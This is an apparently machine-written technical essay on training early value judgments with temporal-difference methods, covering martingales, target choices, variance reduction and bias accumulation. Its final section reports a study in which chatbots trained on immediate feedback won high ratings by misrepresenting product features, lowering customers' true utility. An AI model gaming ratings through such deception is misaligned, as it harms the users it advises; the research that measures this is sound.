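# Training early value judgments to predict later, better-informed ones

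## How a series of judgments can stand in for an outcome not yet known

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods for learning to predict an outcome that is several steps away. A TD method corrects each prediction against the one that follows, whereas a conventional method corrects every earlier prediction against the outcome once it is known. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results on these methods, but Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already adjusted its evaluation of a board position according to its evaluation of the next position. The best-known applications are in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewards.

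The same idea applies to judgments of value. People and AI systems often judge a piece of work more than once, each time with more evidence. A developer who wants good early judgments could train a model to predict the next judgment, without waiting for the last one. Whether that works depends on how the judgments relate to each other and to the work being judged.

### A study judged four times

An AI assistant might propose a study, such as a test of a new prompting method meant to make language models answer more accurately. A judge reads the proposal and scores it from 0 to 10. A team then runs a small pilot, and a judge scores the study again using the pilot data. A judge gives a third score after the full results are in, and a fourth after another laboratory tries to replicate them. The first score takes about an hour of reading, while the replication may come a year later or not happen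 at all.

The notation is as follows.

- U is the true value of the study, meaning how good it really is. Nobody may ever observe it directly.
- J_t is the recorded judgment at stage t, the score that a human or AI judge actually gives. J_1 follows the reading, J_2 the pilot, J_3 the full results and J_4 the replication attempt.
- J_T is the final judgment, the last and best-informed score. In this example T = 4.
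- V_t is a predictor, a trained model that estimates value from the information available at stage t.

J_T can differ from U. Textbook accounts of prediction can treat the two as the same because their outcomes are plain facts, such as whether it rains on Saturday. A verdict on a replication is less reliable. The second laboratory may botch the repeat of a sound study, or both laboratories may rely on the same faulty benchmark and agree on a false result. A predictor trained on J_T learns to forecast the verdict, and it learns about U only as far as the verdict tracks U.

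### The ideal estimate at each stage

The symbol I_t denotes everything the judge at stage t knows. The conditional expectation E[U | I_t] is the average of U over the possibilities that I_t leaves open, each weighted by its probability. Walsh shows in *Notes on Elementary Martingale Theory* that no other estimate computed from I_t has a smaller mean squared error. Squared error is also a standard training loss, and a predictor trained to minimize it converges to the conditional expectation of its target, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

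For simplicity, suppose that U = 10 if the prompting method works and U = 0 if it doesn't, and that 40% of the proposals that read like this one describe methods that work. The ideal estimate after reading the proposal is then 4. Guessing 4 every time gives a mean squared error of 0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 16 = 24, while guessing 5 gives 25.

If pilots go well for 70% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't, they go well 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of the time. The method works in 0.28 / 0.40 = 70% of the studies with good pilots and 0.12 / 0.60 = 20% of those with bad pilots. The ideal estimate therefore rises from 4 to 7 after a good pilot and falls to 2 after a bad one. The average of the new estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4, the same as the original estimate.

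The match does not depend on the numbers chosen. It holds whenever the information is nested, meaning that each later judge knows everything the earlier judges knew, and possibly more. Under that condition

E[ E[U | I_(t+1)] | I_t ] = E[U | I_t].

Today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation of U equals today's expectation of U. This result is usually called the tower property, and *Lecture 13*, a set of university notes on conditioning, lists it as "Tower". Walsh explains it as the principle that the average of sub-averages is the grand average. Studies whose proposals read alike can be divided into two subgroups, those with good pilots and those with bad pilots. Averaging U within each subgroup, and then across the subgroups in proportion to their size, gives the average of U over all these studies. The argument would fail if the pilot judge had never seen the proposal, because her groups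 would no longer be subgroups of the reader's.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given what is known now, is its current value. The ideal estimates of U form a martingale by the tower property, though they can still change a lot. The table continues the example through to the full results, again with invented numbers.

| Ideal estimate on reading | After the pilot | After the full results | Chance of this path |
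|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 24% |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 16% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 48% |

From 7, the estimate goes to 9 with probability 60% and to 4 with probability 40%, which averages 7. Seen from the start, the third column averages 0.24 × 9 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.12 × 6 + 0.48 × 1 = 4. Large moves are therefore fine as long as the earlier judge expects them to average out to zero. If she expected the pilot to lift the score to 5 on average, she should have said 5 already.

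The words "given what is known now" are important to the definition. Walsh illustrates this with a game in which a fair coin decides which of two biased coins is tossed second. One favours heads two to one, and the other favours tails two to one. An even-odds bet on the second toss is fair before the first toss and unfair after it. Similarly, judges' scores may be right on average over all proposals but still drift down for long proposals and up for short ones. If so, a judge who can see a proposal's length has not given the ideal estimate.

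### Where recorded judgments part from the ideal

J_t need not equal E[U | I_t]. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment close to the first and third stages of the example. It began with research ideas that reviewers had already scored after reading them. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a language-model agent had written the other 24. Each of 43 recruited researchers then carried out one idea, spending 103 hours on average. A separately recruited group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

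The mean effectiveness score for the experts' ideas barely changed, from 4.83 on reading to 4.78 after execution, which is about what a martingale would give. The mean for the model's ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13. Scores also fell by about 1.1 points on average across all 43 ideas, so the drift remains even without separating the ideas by source, which the reviewers did not know on reading. Harsher reviewers in the second round could explain part of this fall, though they should have marked down the experts' ideas too. With so few ideas, the exact size of the drift is uncertain, but it is much less uncertain that the model's ideas fell further than the experts' (p = 0.003).

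The overall scores raise another difficulty, because even the experts' ideas lost 0.63 points. The martingale argument assumes that every judge estimates the same U on the same scale. But Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors once they had an executed project in front of them, so "overall" may have meant something slightly different in the two rounds.

Recorded judgments also vary from reviewer to reviewer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the two studies, reports 56.1% agreement among reviewers of the unexecuted ideas. A single J_1 therefore depends quite heavily on which reviewer made it.

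### The two update rules

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning, allows for a reward at every step, and its TD target is the next reward plus a discounted estimate of what follows. In the study example, information arrives at each stage, but the only reward comes at the end and there is no reason to discount it. The target for each judgment is therefore simply the next judgment, and the target for the last one is the actual outcome.

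Monte Carlo: V_t ← V_t + α × (J_T − V_t)

TD: V_t ← V_t + α × (V_(t+1) − V_t), with V_T set equal to J_T

Here α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that one update closes. In a neural network, the same gap is used to adjust the weights, so the estimates for similar studies shift too. Each rule subtracts V_t from a number called the target. Cichosz, in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, writes the TD error in this form for problems where only the final outcome counts, and likewise defines the last "prediction" as the outcome itself. Bootstrapping means using a later estimate as the target instead of the final result.

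Suppose one study follows the second path in the table, so that the predictors give 4, then 7, then 4, and the replication then fails and earns a final judgment of 2. With α = 0.1, the Monte Carlo rule lowers V_1 from 4 to 3.8, V_2 from 7 to 6.5 and V_3 from 4 to 3.8, all of it after the replication. The TD rule raises V_1 from 4 to 4.3 as soon as the pilot is in. It later lowers V_2 to 6.7, and V_3 to 3.8. (These figures use the original estimates as targets throughout.)

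So the two rules push V_1 in opposite directions on the same evidence. Neither push is a mistake, because only the average over many studies matters. If the predictors are already correct, 40% of studies push V_1 up toward 7 and 60% push it down toward 2. The expected TD error is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, so V_1 stays near 4. As a condition on training, the martingale property means that correct predictors have TD errors that average zero.

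Predictors can agree with one another without being accurate. If they answered 5 for every study at every stage, they would agree perfectly, but their answers would contain no information about the studies. Only the last comparison, with the final judgment J_T, would reveal the problem. TD learning can delay the use of the final judgment, but it still needs that judgment or another trustworthy number in its place.

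If the estimates don't change during the run, the Monte Carlo error at any stage is the sum of the TD errors from that stage onward. In the example, 2 − 4 = (7 − 4) + (4 − 7) + (2 − 4). Sutton used this decomposition to show that even the Monte Carlo rule, which waits for the outcome, can compute its updates incrementally as predictions change. The Monte Carlo rule updates V_1 using all three errors, while the TD rule uses only the first. Leaving out the later errors reduces the variance, or random scatter, of the TD target.

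### Recorded targets and predicted targets

"Train each judgment toward the next" can mean training toward the judge's next score or toward the predictor's own next estimate. In Sutton's best-known illustration, these are the same number. On Monday a weatherman gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday he gives 75%. A TD method then raises the prediction for days like Monday. The weatherman both issues the forecasts and learns from them, so there is only one Tuesday number to learn from. In the study example, the judge's score after the pilot, J_2, is separate from the trained predictor's estimate, V_2.

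With recorded targets, V_t trains on the score that the next judge gave:

V_t ← V_t + α × (J_(t+1) − V_t).

With predicted targets, each predictor V_t trains on the next predictor's output, as in the TD rule above. Only the last predictor, V_(T−1), trains on J_T. The TD literature uses this scheme. Sutton derives his simplest method, TD(0), from the ordinary supervised rule by replacing the actual outcome with the learner's own next prediction.

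Suppose the judge of the pilot and the judge of the full results are both enthusiasts who each add one point to the ideal estimate. The study just described would then have the following targets.

| Predictor | Current estimate | Monte Carlo target | Recorded target | Predicted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_1, on reading | 4 | J_4 = 2 | J_2 = 8 | V_2 = 7 |
| V_2, after the pilot | 7 | J_4 = 2 | J_3 = 5 | V_3 = 4 |
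| V_3, after the full results | 4 | J_4 = 2 | J_4 = 2 | J_4 = 2 |

The schemes give the same result at the last stage but differ at earlier ones. With recorded targets, V_t converges to E[J_(t+1) | I_t], the expected opinion of the next judge. With predicted targets, V_3 converges to E[J_4 | I_3]. V_2 then converges to the expectation of that quantity given I_2, which equals E[J_4 | I_2] by the tower property, and the same step gives V_1 = E[J_4 | I_1]. The Monte Carlo rule leads to the same values. The argument for predicted targets requires each predictor to have access to all the information that earlier predictors use.

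Recorded and predicted targets pass different judges' errors on to V_1, so neither scheme is safer in general. If the pilot judge is too enthusiastic and gives 8 after good pilots and 3 after bad ones, recorded targets take V_1 to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, which is a point too high. Predicted targets leave it at 4, provided the final judgment is sound. If instead the pilot judge is accurate and the final judge marks everything a point too low, recorded targets give the right answer of 4, while predicted targets and Monte Carlo both give 3.

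Recorded and predicted targets also require different data. A laboratory with thousands of piloted studies and no replications can train V_1 on recorded targets. Predicted targets require at least some final judgments, and if those are few, errors in V_3 pass to V_2 and then to V_1. With recorded targets, a fault in J_3 affects only V_2. Predicted targets can still use the interim judges, though, because V_2 can take J_2 as an input and learn how much weight to give it.

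Training on recorded targets is ordinary supervised learning, repeated once per stage, because each target is a fixed number. A predicted target changes as the next predictor learns, so TD methods needed their own convergence proofs. Sutton's proof covers predicted targets, for linear predictors in a restricted class of random processes, and does not guarantee anything about what a panel of human judges will write down.

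### Predicting the judges and training the assistant

So far only the predictors have changed, and the assistant has kept proposing studies as before. The task has been to estimate value under a fixed way of acting, which *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls the prediction problem. Finding a better way of acting is the control problem, which a developer takes on as soon as she uses J_1 or V_1 as a reward for the assistant. The assistant is then the agent in training, and the judge whose scores train it is the overseer.

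The change can make a predictor inaccurate even if it was accurate when training began. The 40% figure applied to proposals that read a certain way and came from the old assistant. Training for high scores may produce proposals that read just as well but work only 20% of the time. V_1 would keep giving them a 4, though the ideal estimate is now 2, until enough new pilots came in to correct it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspect that training from human feedback has a similar fault in general, because an evaluator who scores expected consequences relies on a forecast that the AI's output can influence. They propose collecting the feedback after the evaluator has seen the consequences, which may be simulated.

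## The case for training each judgment toward the next

Samuel's checkers program chose its moves with the same scoring formula that he wanted its games to improve. A similar difficulty arises when an assistant is in training. Samuel trained the program toward its own later scores anyway, and his reasons help explain when a later judgment can correct an earlier one.

### A program that corrected its own scores

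Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, scored a board position by adding up 16 weighted terms, such as control of the center, and a term for the piece advantage. To choose a move, it worked through possible continuations, scored the positions at their ends, and carried a score back to the present position, assuming each side would make its best move. Samuel wanted the score of the current position to look like the score at the end of the most probable line of play.

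At each turn, the program compared the score saved from its previous turn with the carried-back score for the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. The difference between the two scores is essentially a TD error, although Samuel adjusted the weights using a running record of correlations rather than by a fixed fraction of that difference.

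Samuel saw that the procedure was circular, since his only measure of performance was the formula he was trying to improve. He answered that the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. A crude formula may not account for a coming exchange of pieces, but it can give the correct piece count once the exchange is over. Searching through the legal moves therefore gave the later score information that the earlier one lacked.

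During a first series of 28 games, the program went from playing extremely poorly to being what Samuel reports as "a better-than-average player", but it learned erratically. One cause was that bad play by the opponent raised the later score, even though the earlier position had been no better than its score indicated. Samuel responded by making upward corrections more cautiously. He also kept the piece-advantage term fixed throughout. Without this fixed term, the program could have made its scores agree by counting something that never changes during a game, such as the number of squares on the board.

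### Better predictions from the same data

Sutton claimed two advantages for TD methods. The first is convenience, because a TD learner can make corrections as it goes along. But the Monte Carlo rule can do the same by adding up TD errors, so convenience is a fairly weak reason to change the target. The second is that TD methods predict more accurately from the same data, which is more surprising because the Monte Carlo rule trains on what really happened.

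In Sutton's example, a board game player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. She reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. The Monte Carlo rule trains the estimate for the unfamiliar position toward a win, while the TD rule trains it toward the bad position's 10% chance of winning. The TD target is better because the win was mostly luck. This assumes that the route into the bad position doesn't affect what follows; otherwise, the TD target is biased.

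He then tested the claim on a random walk. The walk starts in the middle of a row of seven positions, A to G, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The learner must predict the chance that a walk at each of the five inner positions will finish at the right-hand end. The correct answers for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. He tried seven values of a parameter λ, which controls how strongly a change in prediction alters earlier predictions. At λ = 0, only the most recent prediction changes, which is the TD rule used here. At λ = 1, all earlier predictions change equally, which gives the Monte Carlo rule.

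In the first experiment, Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions settled. The average error was smallest at λ = 0 and largest at λ = 1. The error axis of the corrected graph, published in an *Erratum* to the paper, runs from 0.19 to 0.25, so the error at λ = 0 was at most about a quarter lower than at λ = 1. Sutton gives a standard error of roughly 0.01 for each point.

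The Monte Carlo rule did worse even though, after repeated presentation of the training set, it fits the outcomes there as closely as possible. With only ten walks, those outcomes are partly due to luck, and the rule fits the luck too. Sutton proved that the TD rule instead converges to the predictions of the Markov process most likely to have produced the training data. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present one. For the random walk, this means counting how often each position led to each neighbour and using those counts to calculate the chance of finishing on the right.

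The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the network reached a strong intermediate level with only the raw board as input. After he added hand-crafted features, he estimated that it played at a level extremely close to that of the best human players. TD targets can therefore support very strong play, but this result doesn't show how much of the strength came from them, because self-play and the added features also contributed.

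### The variance of one revision

If an outcome is 0 or 1 with even odds, it always lands 0.5 from its mean, so its variance is 0.5² = 0.25. If the ideal estimate moves from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6 one stage after the first judgment, again with even odds, the variance of that later estimate is only 0.1² = 0.01. Averaging four such later estimates gives as precise an estimate of the mean as averaging 100 outcomes, since 0.01 / 4 = 0.25 / 100.

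The remaining variance of 0.24 arises at later stages. To see why the parts add up, write M_t for the ideal estimate E[U | I_t] and D_t for the revision M_(t+1) − M_t. If the last stage reveals U, then

U − M_1 = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_(T−1).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared revisions plus cross-products such as 2 × D_1 × D_2. By the time D_2 occurs, D_1 is a known number, and the martingale property makes the expected value of D_2 zero whatever D_1 was. The cross-products therefore average zero, which leaves

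Var(U | I_1) = E[D_1² | I_1] + E[D_2² | I_1] + … + E[D_(T−1)² | I_1].

The variance of the outcome is the sum of the expected squared revisions, while the variance of a one-step target includes only the first of them. In the prompting study example, where U is 0 or 10 and the first estimate is 4, the sum is 24 if the replication settles the matter.

| Revision | Expected squared size | Share of the variance |
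|---|---|---|
| From reading to pilot | 6.0 | 25% |
| From pilot to full results | 4.8 | 20% |
| From full results to true value | 13.2 | 55% |
| Total | 24.0 | 100% |

An ideal judgment after the pilot is thus a target with a quarter of the variance, so training V_1 to a given precision takes a quarter as many studies. The reduction would be larger if pilots were less informative, because the first revision would be smaller, and it would be slight if pilots settled nearly everything.

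Recorded judgments are noisier than the ideal estimate because judges differ. If pilot judges' scores scatter around that estimate with a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance of J_2 is 6 + 4 = 10, still well below 24. The standard deviation would have to reach about 4.2 points on the ten-point scale to cancel the reduction in variance, and more if the final judges' scores also scatter.

### Where the successor's knowledge comes from

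The calculation treats the successor's estimates as already known. A laboratory that has to learn them from the same studies may save nothing.

Suppose it has run 100 studies, all with proposals that read alike. The pilot went well in 40 of them, and 30 of those methods worked. The pilot went badly in the other 60, and 9 of those methods worked. A table of averages gives V_2 = 7.5 after a good pilot and V_2 = 1.5 after a bad one. Training V_1 toward these numbers gives 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.9. The Monte Carlo rule averages the outcomes directly, and since 39 of the 100 methods worked, it also gives 3.9.

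The two answers will match whatever the counts are, for the same reason that the tower property holds. Individual TD targets vary less than outcomes do, but the table entries have their own errors, which add back exactly the variance that the one-step target left out.

One way to do better is to use a successor with knowledge from outside the data. A pilot judge with years in the field may know that a good pilot means about a 7, even if the laboratory has never finished a study. Samuel's program gained outside knowledge by searching. Training V_1 on such a judge's ratings keeps the lower variance of the one-step target, but V_1 also picks up any bias she has.

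The other way is to pool data from different starting points that lead to the same later stages. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a company that tests 100 designs of a web page. Each visitor sees one design at random. Some click through to a checkout page, which is the same for all designs, and a few of them buy. The Monte Carlo rule rates each design by its own sales. The TD rule estimates the purchase rate at checkout from everyone who got there, then multiplies it by each design's click rate.

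Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, of whom 5% click, and 10% of those who click buy. A design then has about five sales, and the Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of about 45% of the true value. The TD estimate uses about 50 clicks for the design and about 5,000 checkout visits across all designs, so its standard error is about 14%. Its squared error is roughly a tenth of the Monte Carlo estimate's.

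Cheikhi and Russo proved a general formula for this gain, which holds for large datasets from a Markov process when the predictor is a table. Using the variance decomposition above, the formula multiplies each stage's share of the total variance by the fraction of visits to that stage that came through the starting point in question. The sum of these products is the ratio of the TD rule's mean squared error to the Monte Carlo rule's, which they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. In the web example, about 10% of the variance arises at the click, where a design has only its own data. The other 90% arises at checkout, where a design supplies 1% of the data. The ratio is therefore about 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.1.

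The same formula applies to the prompting studies. Suppose the laboratory receives ten kinds of proposals in equal numbers, each with the odds used above, and a pilot result means the same thing for every kind. The variance from the first revision stays at 6, while the later variance falls from 18 to 1.8. The ratio of TD error to Monte Carlo error is then 7.8 / 24, or about a third. With one kind of proposal the ratio is 1, which agrees with the count of 100 studies.

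It also helps explain Sutton's random walk. Every walk starts at D, so all the data about later positions come from walks that have already visited D. The ratio for D is therefore 1, and TD has no advantage there over a simple average that counts each walk once. TD can do better at the other inner positions because, for example, walks that never visited F still provide information about E.

Cheikhi and Russo also ran simulations of a process with five states at each step. With 2,000 sequences of 120 steps, the mean squared error for the value of a starting state was about 5 times smaller under TD. For the difference in value between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller. In a separate simulation, they varied how soon paths from different starting states met. TD's advantage shrank as the paths met later, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the paths met only at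 the end.

The gain is larger for differences between values, which helps a developer who mainly wants to rank proposals. Suppose V_2 is one point too high after a good pilot, and two kinds of proposals lead to good pilots 40% and 50% of the time. Their values are then too high by 0.4 and 0.5, but the difference between them is off by only 0.1. Under the Monte Carlo rule, the two values come from separate studies, so their errors are independent and don't cancel.

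### Pooling and memory

Pooling is somewhat at odds with the nested information that the tower property requires. If the company records a visit as "checkout, reached from design 17", no two designs share a later state, and Cheikhi and Russo point out that TD then behaves like the Monte Carlo rule. Dropping the design from the record restores the gain but biases the target if the design affects who buys.

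A predictor that reads the whole record of a study is in much the same position, since no two records are identical. It can still pool data across records if it gives similar estimates for similar ones, but a Monte Carlo predictor built on the same network gets some of that benefit too. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learned representation should balance accuracy against forgetting. Their theorem is therefore a reason to expect gains from a neural predictor, but not a way to estimate how large they would be.

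Patient data provide some evidence outside the tabular case. In *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, Maystre and Russo use measurements from a series of visits to predict the time until an event such as death. Their method trains the prediction at each visit toward the prediction at the next, adjusted for the time between them. The usual alternative, landmarking, trains every prediction directly on the observed survival time.

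They first simulated a comparison of treatments with only ten patients per treatment. Each treatment gave a different chance of becoming healthy rather than sick, and after that only the patient's health affected survival. Their method ranked the treatments more accurately as more were added, even though each still had only ten patients. Unlike landmarking, it could use the additional patients to improve its estimates for "healthy" and "sick", which all the treatments shared.

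The results on real patients were less dramatic. Maystre and Russo used records of 312 people with a rare liver disease and 467 people with HIV, along with a synthetic dataset. On the liver data, their method reached better final performance than landmarking. On the HIV data, it also beat landmarking, but it was at most slightly better than a model that used only each patient's first visit. The HIV records tracked a single changing measurement, so the later visits probably added little information. These comparisons are encouraging, but they cover only two clinical datasets, and the predictors were much simpler than a language model.

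The clinical records, like the laboratory's, often lack a final outcome. More than half of the patients in each clinical dataset had not had the event when observation ended, and many studies are never replicated. Their method can still use such a record, because the prediction at the last visit stands in for the missing outcome. Judgments may also come at uneven intervals, and *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data* (Fah, Greiner and Dixon, 2026) proposes a version of the method for patients whose visits are unevenly spaced.

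### When the signal arrives sooner

A pilot may finish many months before a replication, so training toward the next judgment can update V_1 much sooner, but only with what V_2 has already learned. Suppose the laboratory is new, all three predictors start at 5, and the first study ends with a final judgment of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and repeated passes over that one study, the estimates change as follows.

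| Pass | V_1 (TD) | V_2 (TD) | V_3 (TD) | V_1 (Monte Carlo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.05 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 5.005 | 5.14 | 6.355 | 6.355 |

When the pilot came in, the update trained V_1 toward V_2, which was also 5, so V_1 did not change. The effect of the final judgment then moved back one link per pass and shrank at every link. Sutton found the same delay in his second experiment, where he presented each training set only once. Every value of λ below 1 still did better than the Monte Carlo rule, but the best value was near 0.3, partly because λ = 0 carries the effect back so slowly.

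He suggested working backward through stored sequences, updating the last prediction first and then moving each earlier one toward the updated value of the next. The new information then reaches V_1 in a single pass, though at this learning rate it still raises V_1 only to 5.005. Maystre and Russo refit the whole model at each round. They proved that, under certain conditions, this takes no more rounds than the number of time steps they predict ahead. They ran 30 rounds in their experiments, and the predictions often settled sooner. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) notes that computing the new targets takes a full pass through the data, which can slow training considerably on large datasets.

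These delays add computing time, which usually matters little compared with a year of waiting for a replication. But more passes cannot make up for missing final judgments. Training each judgment toward the next saves calendar time mainly when a laboratory that has finished many studies receives a new kind of proposal. If V_2 has learned from the old studies what a good pilot is worth, V_1 can learn about the new kind as soon as its first pilots are in, rather than after the replications, as the Monte Carlo rule requires. A laboratory with no finished studies can get the same head start from an experienced judge of pilots.

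The advantage can reverse when pilot results no longer predict the same outcomes. Suppose new models have memorized the answers to the pilots' benchmark, so good pilots no longer predict successful replications. V_1 will still be trained toward a V_2 that overrates good pilots until failed replications have corrected V_3 and then V_2. By contrast, the Monte Carlo rule starts to correct V_1 at the first failed replication.

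## The case for waiting for the final judgment

Even an experienced judge of pilot studies is making a forecast. She has seen how a prompting method did in a small test, but the laboratory wants to know whether it really works. On a strict view, only the final judge has seen the consequences, so a developer should train every predictor with the final judgment as its target, never an earlier score.

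Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in much of machine learning, where developers often train an algorithm to predict one thing while hoping to learn another. A recommender system predicts clicks, though its designers want to know what people prefer. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts diagnoses made in the moment, though its designers want the ones radiologists would reach on reflection. People can click mindlessly and tired experts can make systematic errors, so collecting more clicks or quick diagnoses won't solve the problem.

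*Optimizing the news feed* (Christiano, 2016) was an early statement of the alternative. It proposed that social media feeds optimize for what users would prefer on reflection. *Better Feeds* (2025), a policy report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, similarly calls for feeds that serve long-term user value, and it criticizes platforms that maximize predicted clicks and likes.

### What each target passes on

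How much harm an early judge's mistakes do depends on the choice of target. Write e_t for the error of the judge at stage t, meaning J_t minus the ideal estimate E[U | I_t]. With recorded targets, V_t converges to E[J_(t+1) | I_t]. If the information is nested, the tower property gives

V_t = E[U | I_t] + E[e_(t+1) | I_t].

V_t therefore includes the next judge's full expected error. Errors that average to zero leave it correct. For example, if a pilot judge adds 1.5 points after good pilots and takes off 1 point after bad ones, V_1 is still correct, because 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. But a constant bias, like the enthusiastic pilot judge's one point, shifts V_1 by the full amount, however many pilots she scores.

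With predicted targets, an ideal chain of predictors takes on only the final judge's error. Real predictors also miss their targets, for example because a good pilot means more for one kind of proposal than another and the predictor can only add a fixed number of points for each feature. Write f_t for this fitting error, so that V_t = E[V_(t+1) | I_t] + f_t. Substituting the same expression for each later predictor gives

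V_t = E[U | I_t] + E[f_t + f_(t+1) + … + f_(T−1) | I_t] + E[e_T | I_t].

The fitting errors add up along the chain. Under the Monte Carlo rule, V_t has only its own fitting error and the final judge's error.

Suppose six judges score each study from 0 to 1, which makes five links from V_1 to J_6. The pilot judge overrates every study by 0.10, the final judge is right on average, and each predictor ends up 0.02 above the average of its target.

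| Target for V_1 | Error from the judge | Fitting errors | Total error in V_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded judgment J_2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Predicted judgment V_2 | 0 | 5 × 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Final judgment J_6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Five small fitting errors in the same direction do as much damage here as one badly biased judge, and with ten links the damage would double. If the signs of the errors were random and independent, the five would typically add up to only about 0.045, because the total would grow with the square root of their number. But errors in the same direction are plausible when one network makes all the predictions. A network that overrates confident prose may do so at every stage, since the proposal stays in the record.

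The advantage of waiting also depends on the final judge. If she too overrates every study by 0.10, the Monte Carlo error rises to 0.12, the same as with recorded targets, and the error with predicted targets rises to 0.20.

### A bound on the accumulated error

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a limit on how much fitting errors can grow. They studied linear predictors, which add up weighted features, in a process that never ends. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards or penalties.

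Even the best weights usually leave a linear predictor with some error, ε. TD learning converges to weights whose error is at most

ε × (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ),

where λ is the parameter that Sutton varied in his random walk. At λ = 1, the Monte Carlo rule, the factor is 1, so the predictor reaches the best fit available to it. At λ = 0 the factor is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

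The result for λ = 0 holds because the target contains γ times the learner's own next prediction. Any error in that prediction carries into the target, scaled by γ. If the error at convergence is x, then x ≤ ε + γx, so x ≤ ε / (1 − γ). This bound equals the sum ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which has one discounted fitting error for each link. The six-judge example has no discount and a short chain, so the sum is 5 × 0.02.

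The bound describes a worst case, and a footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter one. The tighter bound's factor at λ = 0 is 1 / √(1 − γ²), or about 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99.

The theorem has several conditions that a series of judgments may not meet. The states must form a Markov process that keeps returning to every state, no feature can be a combination of the others, and the learning rate must shrink on a suitable schedule. The discount γ must also be below 1, but the prompting studies have no discount, and as γ approaches 1 the bound for any λ below 1 grows without limit. The bound is on an average error, weighted by how often each state occurs, so predictions for a rare kind of proposal could be much worse than it suggests.

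The learner must also train on states as often as the process produces them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that the predictions of a linear TD learner can otherwise grow without limit, whereas the Monte Carlo rule would still settle on a best fit for the altered frequencies. They also built a nonlinear predictor that diverged, but called it somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge too.

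A chain of separate predictors that ends in a recorded J_T avoids this danger. V_(T−1) can converge because its target scores are fixed, V_(T−2) can then converge because V_(T−1) has stopped changing, and so on back to V_1. But if a single network makes every prediction, an update meant for V_1 also changes V_2, which is V_1's target.

The conference paper *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* says the bound strongly suggests that a higher λ gives more accurate predictions, but it also notes many experiments in which a λ below 1 led to faster learning. These findings are compatible because the bound applies to predictions after unlimited data, and a laboratory with 50 finished studies has far less data than that.

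### Advice judged before and after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested the value of later feedback with chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot to find out which of three products has it. The chatbot can see the products' true features. The customer then buys one of the products or nothing.

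During training, a larger language model played the customer and picked the better of two interactions. The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons. In the standard version, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the simulated customer chose immediately after the conversation. In the researchers' version, RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought met the requirement.

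The researchers also calculated a true utility that the customer never reported. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.67.

One chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, trained with immediate feedback, reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Some chatbots trained this way claimed that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Hindsight feedback also helped outside shopping. On a benchmark of hallucination tasks, a Llama-3-8B model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight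 feedback.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to use two of the trained chatbots. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
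|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

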